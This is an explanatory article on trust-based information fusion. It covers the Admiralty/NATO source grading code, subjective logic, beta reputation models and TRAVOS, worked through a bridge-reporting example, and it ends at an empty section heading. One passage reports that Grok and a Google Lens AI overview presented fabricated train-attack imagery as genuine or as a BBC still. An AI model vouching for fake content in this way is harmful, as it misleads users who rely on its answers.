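# Combining information from many sources by how far each can be trusted, in military and civil systems

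## What trust-based fusion is and where it is used

Trust-based information fusion is a family of methods that combine several reports on one question into a single belief, giving more weight to more reliable sources. They are needed when reports disagree and nobody can check the facts before a decision is due. Researchers have worked on the problem for military intelligence, sensor networks, online markets and web search.

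A *source* is anyone or anything that supplies reports, such as an informant, a camera, a website or another program. A *report* is what one source states about the question. The *relying party* is the person or program that receives the reports and must form a belief from them; a person in this role is usually called an *analyst*. *Fusion* is the step that combines the reports. *Trust* is the relying party's estimate of how likely a source is to report correctly on a given kind of question.

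*Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) illustrates trust-based fusion with an example about car trouble. Alice asks her neighbour Bob what is wrong with her car. If she trusts him on car mechanics, she takes his advice. If she does not, she discounts it, meaning she gives it less weight. She then asks a second neighbour, Clark, who contradicts Bob. Alice now has two conflicting reports to fuse, and she has reason to think that at least one of her neighbours is unreliable about cars.

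The same kind of problem arises in military work. Suppose an analyst must find out whether a bridge is passable. Six sources have reported, and the analyst knows how often each was right in the past.

| Source | Past reports right | Past reports wrong | Report on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 8 | 2 | Not passable |
| Drone | 17 | 1 | Not passable |
| Four local social-media accounts | 6 each | 2 each | Passable |

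A head count gives four to two for "passable".

### Why counting reports fails

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) sets out conditions under which it is sound to choose the answer that the most sources give. If all the sources are equally accurate, work independently, and are more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, then each additional source that gives an answer makes it more probable. When those conditions don't hold, the paper calls the method "naive voting".

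Sources are rarely equally accurate, even where one would expect them to be. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, examined websites that publish stock and flight data, which they had believed to be fairly clean. The sites disagreed with one another a great deal, and some had quite low accuracy. Counting votes gives the inaccurate sites the same weight as the accurate ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) describes voting as "stateless" because the relying party learns nothing about the sources from one question to the next, so a source with a long run of errors keeps its full vote. Counting also offers no way to break ties except at random, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out.

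Copying between sources does more damage than differences in their accuracy. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five researchers, the second about three and the third about two. A vote among these three sources gets four researchers right and ties on the last. The fourth and fifth sources copy the third, and the fifth adds an error of its own. When they are included, each of the third source's mistakes gets three votes, and the vote gets three of the five researchers wrong, even though the two added sources contain no new observations. Similarly, four social-media accounts that repost one eyewitness provide only one observation.

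Discarding every source that agrees with another would be a mistake. Accurate sources often agree because they describe the same facts, and a source that copies another may check some of what it copies or add material of its own. The relying party therefore needs some estimate of how reliable each source is and how much its reports depend on those of other sources.

### Trust, decisions and deception

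"I trust the rope" can mean that the rope will probably hold, or that the speaker is about to climb down it. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls the first *reliability trust* and the second *decision trust*, and gives the example of a fire drill in which people are asked to abseil from a third-floor window on an old rope that seems to be deteriorating. A sensible person would refuse during the drill but use the rope in a real fire if the window were the only way out. The person thinks the rope is equally likely to hold in both cases, but refusing is more dangerous in the fire.

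Fusion uses reliability trust, which is an estimate of how reliable a source is, regardless of what is at stake. Because the stakes are left out, several people can share one belief and act on it differently. An ambulance driver and the commander of a supply convoy, for example, may agree on the odds that a bridge is passable but make opposite choices about crossing it. The estimate also applies only to a particular task, so Alice may trust Bob to look after her child but not to repair her car.

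*Trustworthiness* is a quality that a source actually has, and *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) treats it as what trust and reputation systems are meant to measure. *Reputation* is an estimate based on the experience of many parties. Trust can differ from reputation, because a relying party with private knowledge of a source may reasonably say, in Jøsang's example, "I trust you despite your bad reputation."

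*TAF* (2013), a framework by Etuk, Norman and colleagues for judging streams of reports, distinguishes two causes of unreliable reports. A source may have an imperfect view of events and report wrongly in good faith, or it may see events correctly and report something else in order to mislead. Some fusion algorithms build in a related distinction. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve fusion algorithms, including one that defines a source's reliability as the probability that it asserts the truth and another that defines it as the probability that it both knows the truth and asserts it.

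The cause of a source's errors affects how well its past record predicts its future reliability. A worn instrument will probably keep failing at about the same rate, but a liar can choose when to lie and may report accurately for months before giving a false report on something important.

*Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) shows how the circumstances of a report affect how far it can be trusted. In its example, an analyst wants to know whether an area contains a certain type of weapon and depends on a sensor with a history of failures. If the failures were random and engineers have just serviced the sensor, its record is a fair guide. If the failures usually follow sandstorms and the reading came just after one, the reading is probably wrong. If the sensor works but stands in territory that the enemy controls, the enemy may be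 feeding it false signals, so a prudent analyst sets the reading aside without concluding that it is false.

After the sandstorm, the analyst has evidence against the reading, but in enemy territory there is no usable evidence either way. A single probability cannot express this difference, because 50 per cent could reflect thorough study of a coin or complete ignorance.

### Opinions in subjective logic

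Subjective logic, Jøsang's extension of probability theory, keeps ignorance as a separate quantity. Its basic unit is the *opinion*, a set of four numbers (b, d, u, a) about a statement such as "the bridge is passable". Belief, b, is the share of support for the statement, and disbelief, d, is the share against it. Uncertainty, u, is the share that the evidence leaves open. These three always add up to one:

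b + d + u = 1

The fourth number, a, is the *base rate*, the probability that the relying party assumes before seeing any evidence about the particular case. Whenever a decision calls for an ordinary probability, the relying party divides the open share according to the base rate. The result is the *projected probability*:

P = b + a·u

Jøsang and colleagues give the example opinion (0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0.75), which lists belief, disbelief, uncertainty (u) and base rate. The evidence leans against the statement, with twice as much disbelief as belief. But statements of this kind are true three times in four, and applying that base rate to the uncertain 0.40 gives a projected probability of 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50. An opinion with u = 1 is *vacuous* because it contains no evidence, while one with u = 0 is *dogmatic* and behaves exactly like an ordinary probability.

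Opinions can come straight from counts of evidence. *PaTAS* (2025), a paper on trust in neural networks, gives the usual conversion. With r observations for a statement and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + W),  d = s / (r + s + W),  u = W / (r + s + W)

where W is the weight of the prior assumption, normally 2 for a yes-or-no question. Uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate, whichever way they point.

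Two travellers consider the statement "the ferry will sail tomorrow". One has no information about the ferry. The other has watched it for 100 days and seen it sail on 50 of them.

| | No evidence | 50 days for, 50 against |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | 0, 0, 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
| Projected probability, base rate 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Projected probability, base rate 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
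| Base rate 0.5, after five more days on which the ferry sails | 0.86 | 0.52 |

With a base rate of 0.5, both travellers would estimate the probability at 0.50. Changing the base rate would shift the first traveller's estimate by the full amount of the change but hardly affect the second's. Five sailings in a row would also move the first estimate much more than the second. In fusion, the second traveller's opinion should have more influence on the result because it is based on evidence, while the first traveller's 0.50 is only a placeholder.

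The base rate should be treated with some suspicion for the same reason. Jøsang and colleagues describe a tourist who asks a stranger where the locals eat. She knows nothing about him, so her trust in him is vacuous, but she assumes that locals generally give good advice and accepts his almost fully. Then a fellow traveller tells her that the restaurant is bad and that there were no locals in it. Her confidence had come entirely from her assumption about locals, but anyone who saw only the projected probability would have thought it was based on knowledge of the man.

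The four-part opinion has lasted. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) presents it in the same form.

### Where the problem arises

Coalition warfare was an early and demanding setting for trust-based fusion. Partners bring their own sensors, informants, networks and security rules, and trust one another to varying degrees. Etuk and colleagues model an analyst who receives streams of reports from sources in several organisations, on questions that range from whether it is snowing to whether terrorist groups are planning attacks together. Intelligence staffs have traditionally recorded their trust in such sources as letter-and-number grades. Much of the material is also informal. Verma and Watson (2016), in *Network and Information Sciences (NIS) International Technology Alliance (ITA)*, say that 80 per cent of the data behind decisions is unstructured.

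Civil authorities face the problem when the public reports on traffic and disasters. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a photograph spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, the operator, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while inspectors checked it, and 32 services ran late, as 1News reported in *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The photograph was fake, but Network Rail mistook it for real, according to the OECD's incident entry, *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). Even a small chance that it was genuine could have justified an inspection, though, because a derailment would be much worse than a delay. As in Jøsang's rope example, someone can have low reliability trust in a source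 and still decide to act on it.

Online marketplaces use reputation to help strangers decide whether to trade with one another. Buyers and sellers on eBay can rate each other after a sale, and Jøsang cites a study in which 60.7 per cent of buyers and 51.7 per cent of sellers did so. Those rates are high, given that rating mainly benefits other people. The ratings also discourage cheating, so they are useful even when they measure trustworthiness poorly. Jøsang acknowledges that a shop that earns money from sales has little reason to correct ratings that are too favourable.

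Web search is a fusion problem on a very large scale. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, treats a link as a vote for the page it points to. The weight of each vote is the linking page's score divided by the number of links on that page, so a link from a well-regarded page with few links counts the most. Spammers responded by planting links on discussion boards, guest books and blogs. In early 2005 Google announced a tag that website owners could attach to a link so that it would not count. Jøsang notes that this also gave site owners a motive to tag genuine links, so the scores reflected less of the real web.

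Search tools that write their own answers can also lead people to trust false information. Full Fact, in *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* (2025), examined an AI-generated image of an injured man in a railway carriage. The chatbot Grok told users that the image appeared to be genuine. A Google Lens overview linked to a BBC article about the attack and described the image, without evidence, as a still from a BBC news report, so readers who trust the BBC might trust the image too.

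### The research programme behind much of the early work

Much of the early military research came from one programme, the Network and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence started it in May 2006, and it ran for ten years. IBM led a consortium of 25 companies and universities from the two countries. The programme was worth up to $135.8 million, according to *ITA wins transatlantic research agreement* in Microwave Journal.

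The programme aimed to help coalition teams form quickly and share information securely, and several of its projects dealt with trust. One built a framework for managing trust and risk among coalition partners. Another looked for ways to describe the quality of sensor data so that recipients could weigh it properly. A later project studied how groups reason together from uncertain information. To keep the research close to military needs, the programme had researchers work on scenarios set in an invented country, including a hostage rescue, an outbreak of waterborne disease and insurgents with a dirty bomb. Etuk and colleagues, of the University of Aberdeen and IBM, developed their framework with funding from the programme.

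Verma and Watson, both of IBM, count more than 1,200 publications from the programme's ten years and report warm praise from its external reviewers. The two governments later set up a successor, which the U.S. Army described in *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence*. There is less evidence of the work on trust being used in the field. Verma and Watson's summary of the technologies that moved into applied use lists a messaging system, a distributed database, a tool for assigning sensors to missions, a knowledge store that uses a restricted form of English, and a library for managing security policies. None of the five is mainly for weighting sources by trust.

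## Grading sources and reports by hand

Intelligence staffs grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. This system is called the *Admiralty code* or the NATO system. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed it during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who worked in the division, credited it to the director, John Godfrey. According to SANS, an organisation that trains cyber-security staff, the grades helped officers compare reports on the same observation, which often arrived weeks or months apart. NATO members and the Five Eyes intelligence partners still use the code.

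Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the official definitions, which come to this:

| Source | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a perfect record |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; a record of mostly valid information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has supplied valid information before |
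| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has supplied valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Not authentic, trustworthy or competent; a record of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

| Content | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it; fits the other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; fits the other information |
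| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed; possible; there is no other information |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

The last grade on each scale, F for sources and 6 for reports, means that there is no basis for a judgment, so the worst grades are E and 5. A source with a bad record gets an E, while an informant reporting for the first time gets an F. A report gets a 5 if other information contradicts it and a 6 if there is nothing to compare it with. In subjective logic, an F would be a vacuous opinion, and an E would be an opinion with a lot of disbelief.

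Two guides to cyber-threat intelligence, published on the same website, give the grade F incompatible meanings. *Source Reliability* recommends an F for first-use sources and anonymous social-media accounts until they have a track record. *Source Rating* uses D for unknown reliability and reserves F for false or manipulated sources, which it excludes from decisions entirely. Anyone who applied the second guide to grades from the first would discard the reports of every new source.

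### Grading one report

Suppose the patrol in the bridge example reports first and says the bridge is not passable. The officer starts by grading the source. The patrol has been right eight times out of ten, which fits "usually reliable", so the officer gives it a B. The definitions contain no percentages, so a stricter officer might choose C.

The officer then rates the content with a number. NATO doctrine tells officers to judge source and content independently, so the letter should not affect the number. The number depends on what else is known about the bridge. If there is only a flood warning for the river, the report agrees with some other information and gets a 3, which makes it B3.

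Footage from the drone then also shows that the bridge is not passable. Because this independently confirms the patrol's report, the officer raises the report's grade to B1. If the drone's operators had only passed on what the patrol told them, the grade should have stayed at B3.

Then the four social-media accounts say that the bridge is passable. Other sources have now both confirmed and contradicted the patrol's report, and no grade fits. A 1 requires the report to be consistent with other information, and a 5 requires it to be unconfirmed. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, raises the similar difficulty that a few sources might confirm one another on something highly improbable. Icard points out that if a 4 means that there is no other information, it is hard to tell from a 6.

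*A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (2012) criticises both scales. The letter reflects a source's past performance but not its current working conditions, so a sensor with a good record would keep its B after a sandstorm. The number combines two different properties, confirmation and consistency, which is why the bridge report has no proper grade.

### How officers use the scales

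In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that US Army intelligence staff gave to reports during field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of 695 pairs of grades, 608 (87 per cent) lay on the diagonal A1, B2, C3, D4, E5, F6, where the letter and the number hold the same position on their scales. B2 alone accounted for about three-quarters. Of the other 87 pairs, 75 had a higher grade for the source than for the content, and 12 had a lower one.

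Reliable sources tend to send true reports, so the two grades should often agree even when officers follow the rule and judge them separately. This pattern therefore does not prove that the officers broke the rule. But if three reports in four are B2, the code does little to distinguish one report from another.

A follow-up by Baker and Mace gives clearer evidence of error because it compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with an instructor's solution. The officers differed from the solution about 15 per cent of the time on reliability and 49 per cent on credibility. A flow chart that broke the task into simple questions did not improve their grading.

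Samet, at the US Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences, studied how officers interpret grades that someone else has assigned. The participants were 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 others for incoherent answers, so the results may make the grading code look clearer than it is.

In one task, a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and the captains estimated what it had been. Ten considered every possible grade equally likely. The other 27 expected the missing grade to match the surviving one, so a C source would most probably go with a 3. When Samet asked whether they could make the two judgements independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

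In another task, two reports named different camps as the target of an attack. One report had the better source and the other had the better credibility grade. The captains chose the more credible report 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

The captains also converted grades into probabilities. They largely agreed on the order of the combined grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains' rankings. They disagreed much more about the probabilities themselves, assigning from 0.40 to 0.80 to "possibly true" and from 0.03 to 0.53 to "improbable". One captain could therefore assign a higher probability to "improbable" than another assigned to "possibly true".

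More recent research comes largely from Daniel Mandel, Daniel Irwin and their colleagues. In a 2023 study, they found that the probabilities people assigned to the grades fell into two groups, a favourable one (A to C and 1 to 3) and an unfavourable one (D, E, 4 and 5). The average probabilities for F and 6 lay in between. Many readers may in effect be using three grades on each scale instead of six.

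Mandel also took part in a larger study, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 74 Canadian and British analysts, only 62 per cent of whom said they were familiar with the scales, and 175 members of the public. Participants saw pairs of grades without a report and used sliders to rate how accurate, informative, trustworthy and usable such information would be. The analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, which fits Samet's finding that credibility matters more, but the difference was small, and they showed no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When they rated trustworthiness, they gave more weight to the source. How much each grade matters seems to depend on what the reader has to decide.

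The 2023 study also suggested that people repeat their own judgements more consistently when the letter and number agree. Kelly and colleagues found that this result depended on the measure of error, which tended to be lower for answers near the ends of the scale. With a different measure, people were most consistent on grades whose letter and number partly disagreed, such as A3.

### A logic for combining the two grades

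Icard proposes a formal logic that combines the two grades into one. It uses credibility as the main grade and adjusts it for reliability, partly because Samet's results suggested that officers already think this way. Newer results from Kelly and colleagues make that assumption less certain.

The logic represents an officer's view as a set of possible situations ranked by plausibility. In each situation the message is either true or false, and so is each piece of evidence that bears on it. Situations in which at least some of the evidence is true have degrees from 1, the most plausible, to 5, and those in which none of it is true have degree 6. For example, a message has credibility 2 if it is true in all situations of degree 2.

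The source's letter then changes the ranking. For situations in which the message is true and there is some evidence,

new degree = old degree − k, kept between 1 and 5

where k is 3 for an A source, 2 for B, 1 for C, 0 for F, −1 for D and −2 for E. Situations in which the message is false move by the same amount in the opposite direction. If there is no evidence, the letter alone decides: A gives the message a 1, B a 2, and so on down to E, which gives it a 5. An F leaves it at 6.

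Icard's example is a message from a source in a country at war: "My country is building 8 nuclear submarines". The officer considers two pieces of evidence, a delivery of eight submarine hulls and a decision to buy nuclear reactors. A source with a D grade weakens the message whenever there is evidence for it:

| True evidence | Credibility before | Credibility after |
|---|---|---|
| Hulls and reactors | 1 | 2 |
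| Hulls only | 2 | 3 |
| Reactors only | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 6 | 4 |

The adjustment can remove a distinction or create one. With the hulls only, the message started at 2 and its denial at 4, but both are now at 3 and the officer cannot choose between them. With the reactors only, both started at 3, but the denial is now ahead, at 2 against the message's 4.

The main benefit of Icard's logic is that it makes mixed grades comparable. The code gives no rule for choosing between a B5 report and a D2 report, but Icard's logic gives both a 3. It also treats grade 4 as moderate doubt, which separates it from grade 6. When Icard groups the grades into three bands and averages them, the scores rank nine types of message in the same order as an earlier classification, from true information given honestly to outright lies. This shows that the two schemes are compatible, but Icard does not test whether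 the scores help officers judge real reports.

Some of the results are hard to accept. A "doubtfully true" message from an A source is raised to 1, "confirmed", so that rating no longer means that a second source exists. If the only evidence is a message from an E source, the message becomes improbable and its denial highly plausible. That would be right for a source that is usually wrong, but a source that guesses provides no evidence either way. Icard concedes that the sizes of the adjustments may seem somewhat arbitrary.

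### Turning grades into numbers

Fusion software usually needs probabilities. The simplest way to get them is a lookup table, and Samet provides one. These are the captains' average estimates that a report with a given pair of grades is true:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
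| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

One step in credibility changes the estimate by about 0.15 on average, and one step in reliability by about 0.07. Individual estimates varied widely, especially for mixed grades, and those for E1 ran from about 0.35 to 1.00. The estimates are also only opinions about what the grades mean, so an organisation that knows how its past reports turned out would do better to count how often its own B2 reports were true.

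Samet left F and 6 out of this task because no number could represent them. A program should therefore store them as vacuous opinions rather than as 0.5.

The other letters don't show how much evidence they are based on. The patrol, with 8 correct reports out of 10, and a veteran informant, with 80 out of 100, might both get a B, but the uncertainty would be 0.17 in an opinion about the patrol and only 0.02 in one about the informant. A program should therefore keep the counts if they exist.

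A more serious problem is that the program can count the agreement between reports twice, once in the grades and once when it fuses them. Suppose the patrol's and the drone's reports are both graded B3 before anyone compares them. The table gives each a probability of 0.67. If the program starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent, together they make it about 0.80 probable that the bridge is impassable. If officers first raise both reports to B1 because they confirm each other, each has a probability of 0.92, and the same calculation gives more than 0.99. To avoid this, the program should use credibility grades from before the comparison, or use only the letters and work out the corroboration itself.

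Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's measured reliability. Twenty-one of the 37 captains favoured a single scale. A single number would be easier to calculate with, but a reader could no longer see whether the doubt was about the source or the content. It would also include corroboration in every report's number, which causes the double counting.

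Defenders of the code value it mainly as a way for people to communicate. According to pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an analyst can learn from a B2 grade, before reading the report, that the source has a strong record, the content fits other reporting, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Samet's results partly support the claim that the code is a shared language, since the captains mostly agreed on which grades were better even though they disagreed about the probabilities.

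The grades also leave a written record of what the first officer thought, so a later reader can revise the grade if the source turns out to be unreliable. Software can preserve that record. *Admiralty Scale*, a file of definitions for software that handles such reports, provides a machine-readable tag for each grade.

Someone still has to grade every report, which was practical when reports arrived slowly. But in *Towards Automatic Veracity Assessment of Open Source Information*, García Lozano, Franke and colleagues consider manual assessment infeasible for open-source material because there is too much of it, it arrives too fast and it takes too many forms.

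## Estimating how reliable each source is

A program can rate sources without an officer's help if someone has checked their past reports against the facts. In the bridge example, the analyst has such a record for all six sources. A new source has no record, so whoever relies on it must ask others about it or compare it with similar sources. Sometimes nobody learns the facts, and the program has to estimate reliability from the reports alone.

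### Counting checked reports

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) estimate future behaviour from a record of good and bad experiences. They designed the system for online markets, but the calculation is the same for sources of reports.

Suppose a source is right with some fixed but unknown probability θ. The chance that it produces a particular record of r right and s wrong reports is then

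θ^r × (1 − θ)^s

If the relying party starts out thinking that all values of θ are equally likely, Bayes' rule makes each value likely in proportion to this expression. The result is a curve called a beta distribution, and its average is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the share of right reports after adding two imaginary ones, one right and one wrong. For a base rate a other than 0.5, the relying party divides the two imaginary reports in that proportion:

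expected reliability = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

This is also the projected probability of the opinion that subjective logic derives from the same counts, with W = 2.

With a base rate of 0.5, the bridge sources come out as follows:

| Source | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected reliability | Chance that the true figure is within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol (8 right, 2 wrong) | 8/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
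| Drone (17 right, 1 wrong) | 17/20 | 1/20 | 2/20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Each account (6 right, 2 wrong) | 6/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The plain success rates are higher, at 0.80, 0.94 and 0.75. The imaginary reports pull each estimate towards the base rate, most strongly when a source has few real reports. A source whose only report was right has a success rate of 100 per cent but an expected reliability of 0.67.

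The last column shows a measure of confidence from *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), which is the area under the beta curve within a chosen distance of the estimate. In TRAVOS, a relying party whose confidence falls below a set minimum asks others for their experience. If the analyst set the minimum at 0.95, only the drone's record would be long enough to use on its own.

Reports need not count equally. Jøsang and Ismail allow a partly satisfactory experience to add, say, half a point to both the positive and negative counts, and they suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had obtained good ratings beforehand by praising each other and making honest sales. An analyst could similarly give less weight to correct reports about trivial matters.

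The record also depends on which reports people check. If a source says that a bridge is passable, the next convoy will find out whether it is, but if the source says that the bridge is down, drivers stay away and the report may never be checked. The record then mostly shows how reliable the source's "passable" reports are, although the analyst may need to know how reliable its "down" reports are.

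### Old evidence and different subjects

ElSalamouny (2009) describes the beta model as static because it assumes that the probability of a good outcome never changes. Sensors wear out, however, and informants lose access. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. Each time a new result arrives, the program multiplies the old counts by λ before adding it:

new r = λ × old r + 1 if the report was right
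new s = λ × old s + 1 if the report was wrong

The count that does not gain a point still shrinks. With λ = 1 the program forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it remembers only the latest report. Jøsang and Ismail try the formula on 25 good results followed by 25 bad ones. Expressed as expected reliability, such a sequence gives:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 25 right reports | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
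| After 25 wrong reports as well | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Wrong reports needed to bring the estimate below 0.5 | 26 | 7 | 1 |

A program that gives old reports full weight still rates the source at 0.50 after 25 errors in a row. A forgetting factor of 0.9 reveals the change after seven errors, but it also keeps uncertainty about a steady source at one-sixth or above, because the counts can never add up to more than 10. The patrol's uncertainty is already down to one-sixth after only ten reports.

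This kind of forgetting depends on the number of reports, not their dates. An informant who has been silent for two years therefore keeps the full value of an old record unless the program also reduces the counts as time passes.

Another approach is to model the change in reliability directly. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) describes models in which reliability at each step is a fraction of its previous value, such as 0.85, plus some random variation. These models suit sensor networks in changing conditions, but need more computing. Without new evidence, the fraction also makes a high estimate drift down towards distrust. Forgetting old counts instead returns the estimate to the base rate, which better represents a lack of recent information.

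Because trust applies only to a particular kind of question, Teacy and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record for each kind. Suppose four of the patrol's ten reports were about bridges, and both of its errors were among them. Its expected reliability would be 0.50 on bridges and 0.88 on everything else, so the overall figure of 0.75 would be too high for a question about bridges. But the bridge estimate would be based on only four reports, giving it an uncertainty of one-third, and two errors in four could easily be bad luck.

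Separate records don't help when a subject or situation is new. Cerutti and colleagues consider a sensor that may have failed in a sandstorm or come under enemy influence. They keep one record and adjust it with a second opinion about whether that record applies. They set four requirements for the adjustment. Full belief that the record applies should leave trust unchanged, full disbelief should produce full disbelief in the source, and complete uncertainty should produce a vacuous opinion, which contains neither belief nor disbelief. The adjustment should also never raise belief in the source. None of the eleven existing operators they examined met all four requirements, so they defined a new one.

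Their treatment of disbelief has the same weakness as Icard's treatment of E sources. It suits a sensor that gives the opposite of the true reading in a sandstorm, but not one whose readings become random.

### Asking others about a new source

Suppose a lorry driver offers the analyst a report on the bridge. The analyst has never dealt with the driver, but a police liaison officer has, and says that the driver was right 18 times and wrong twice. The officer acts as a *referee*, someone who describes their experience with another source.

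Jøsang and Ismail combine several people's experience by adding their counts. If the analyst simply accepted the officer's figures, the driver's expected reliability would be 0.86. Teacy and colleagues say that this is sound only if the source behaves the same way towards everyone and the referee reports truthfully. An informant who is honest with one organisation may mislead another, so even an honest referee can give the wrong impression. The counts must also describe separate experiences, because two referees who watched the same 20 reports have only 20 observations between them.

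A dishonest referee can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, about 800 observations put a trading partner's reliability at 0.66. A second record of 400 observations, half of them good, lowers the combined figure to 0.61. If the second record had 10,000 observations, again half good, the combined figure would fall to 0.51 and the first record would have little effect.

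The relying party can protect itself by giving the referee's recommendation less weight. Suppose the officer has recommended other sources just as highly before, and nine of ten later reports from those sources were right. Liu describes a simple rule that multiplies the referee's counts by the trust placed in the referee, here 0.83. Jøsang and Ismail instead use discounting, which multiplies the referee's belief and disbelief about the source by the relying party's belief in the referee, here 0.75, and treats everything else as uncertainty.

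TRAVOS, a system by Teacy and colleagues, checks the outcomes of similar past recommendations. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, and the officer's figure of 0.86 falls in the top one. The program then finds every earlier case in which the officer's recommendation fell in that band. In those cases, nine reports were right and one was wrong, which gives a beta curve with 68 per cent of its area between 0.8 and 1. This share, ρ, is the estimated probability that the recommendation is accurate.

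TRAVOS then moves the recommendation towards complete ignorance, which is a flat curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

new average = 0.5 + ρ × (old average − 0.5)
new standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (old standard deviation − 0.289)

The average falls from 0.86 to 0.75 and the curve becomes much wider. The program then calculates the counts that would produce a curve of that shape, about 5.3 right and 1.1 wrong, so 20 reported observations now count as about six.

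| Treatment of the officer's figures | Right, wrong | Driver's expected reliability | After three wrong reports to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 18, 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Multiply by trust | 15, 1.7 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Discount | 3.9, 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| TRAVOS | 5.3, 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The methods differ more in how much weight they give the recommendation than in their initial estimates. With discounting or TRAVOS, the driver's estimated reliability falls close to 0.5 after three errors, because the analyst's own experience soon outweighs the officer's.

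The difference grows if the officer claims 1,800 right reports and 200 wrong. The claim would count as almost 1,700 observations with multiplication by trust, about 16 with TRAVOS, and just under six with discounting. This is a strong reason to avoid simple multiplication in software that receives recommendations from strangers.

In TRAVOS, a referee without a history starts with low weight. The curve for an unknown referee is flat, so a fifth of its area lies in each band and ρ is 0.2. If earlier recommendations in the band proved inaccurate, ρ approaches zero and the new one has almost no effect. This discards some useful information, because a program could learn to reverse the recommendations of a referee who always reports the opposite of the truth.

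Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose true reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A customer with no experience of the providers asked 20 referees about them. Some referees were accurate, some added random errors, and some lied as badly as they could, for example by reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. They compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta reputation system that ignores opinions far from the average.

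When half the referees lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the rival system throughout, and it improved as the customer learned which referees to believe. The rival system kept no record of the referees, so it did not improve. When all 20 referees lied, both systems did worse than a customer who guessed 0.5 for every provider, although TRAVOS did less badly. Filtering out unusual opinions had a small advantage when all the referees made random errors and the customer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Those errors tended to cancel out, so the average was a good guide.

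Referrals can also increase errors for a customer who already has some direct experience. When half the referees lied and there were only ten past dealings with each, adding referrals to direct experience temporarily produced larger errors than direct experience alone. This did not happen with 20 past dealings. The result supports Teacy and colleagues' rule of asking others only when confidence is low.

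The simulated referees never changed their behaviour, which is what TRAVOS assumes. Liu points out that TRAVOS cannot reduce the weight of old recommendations and needs a long history with each referee. Such histories are rare in large markets. Liu cites a study of five months of eBay trading in which 89 per cent of buyer and seller pairs dealt with each other only once. TRAVOS is a better fit for intelligence work, where a small group of liaison officers may exchange recommendations for years.

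When there is little history, a relying party can compare its own ratings of sources it already knows with a referee's ratings of the same sources. Liu describes a method that measures how well the two sets of ratings match. The relying party does not have to wait to see how new recommendations turn out. It can also use the method when a referee is honest but has different standards.

### Judging a new source by its features

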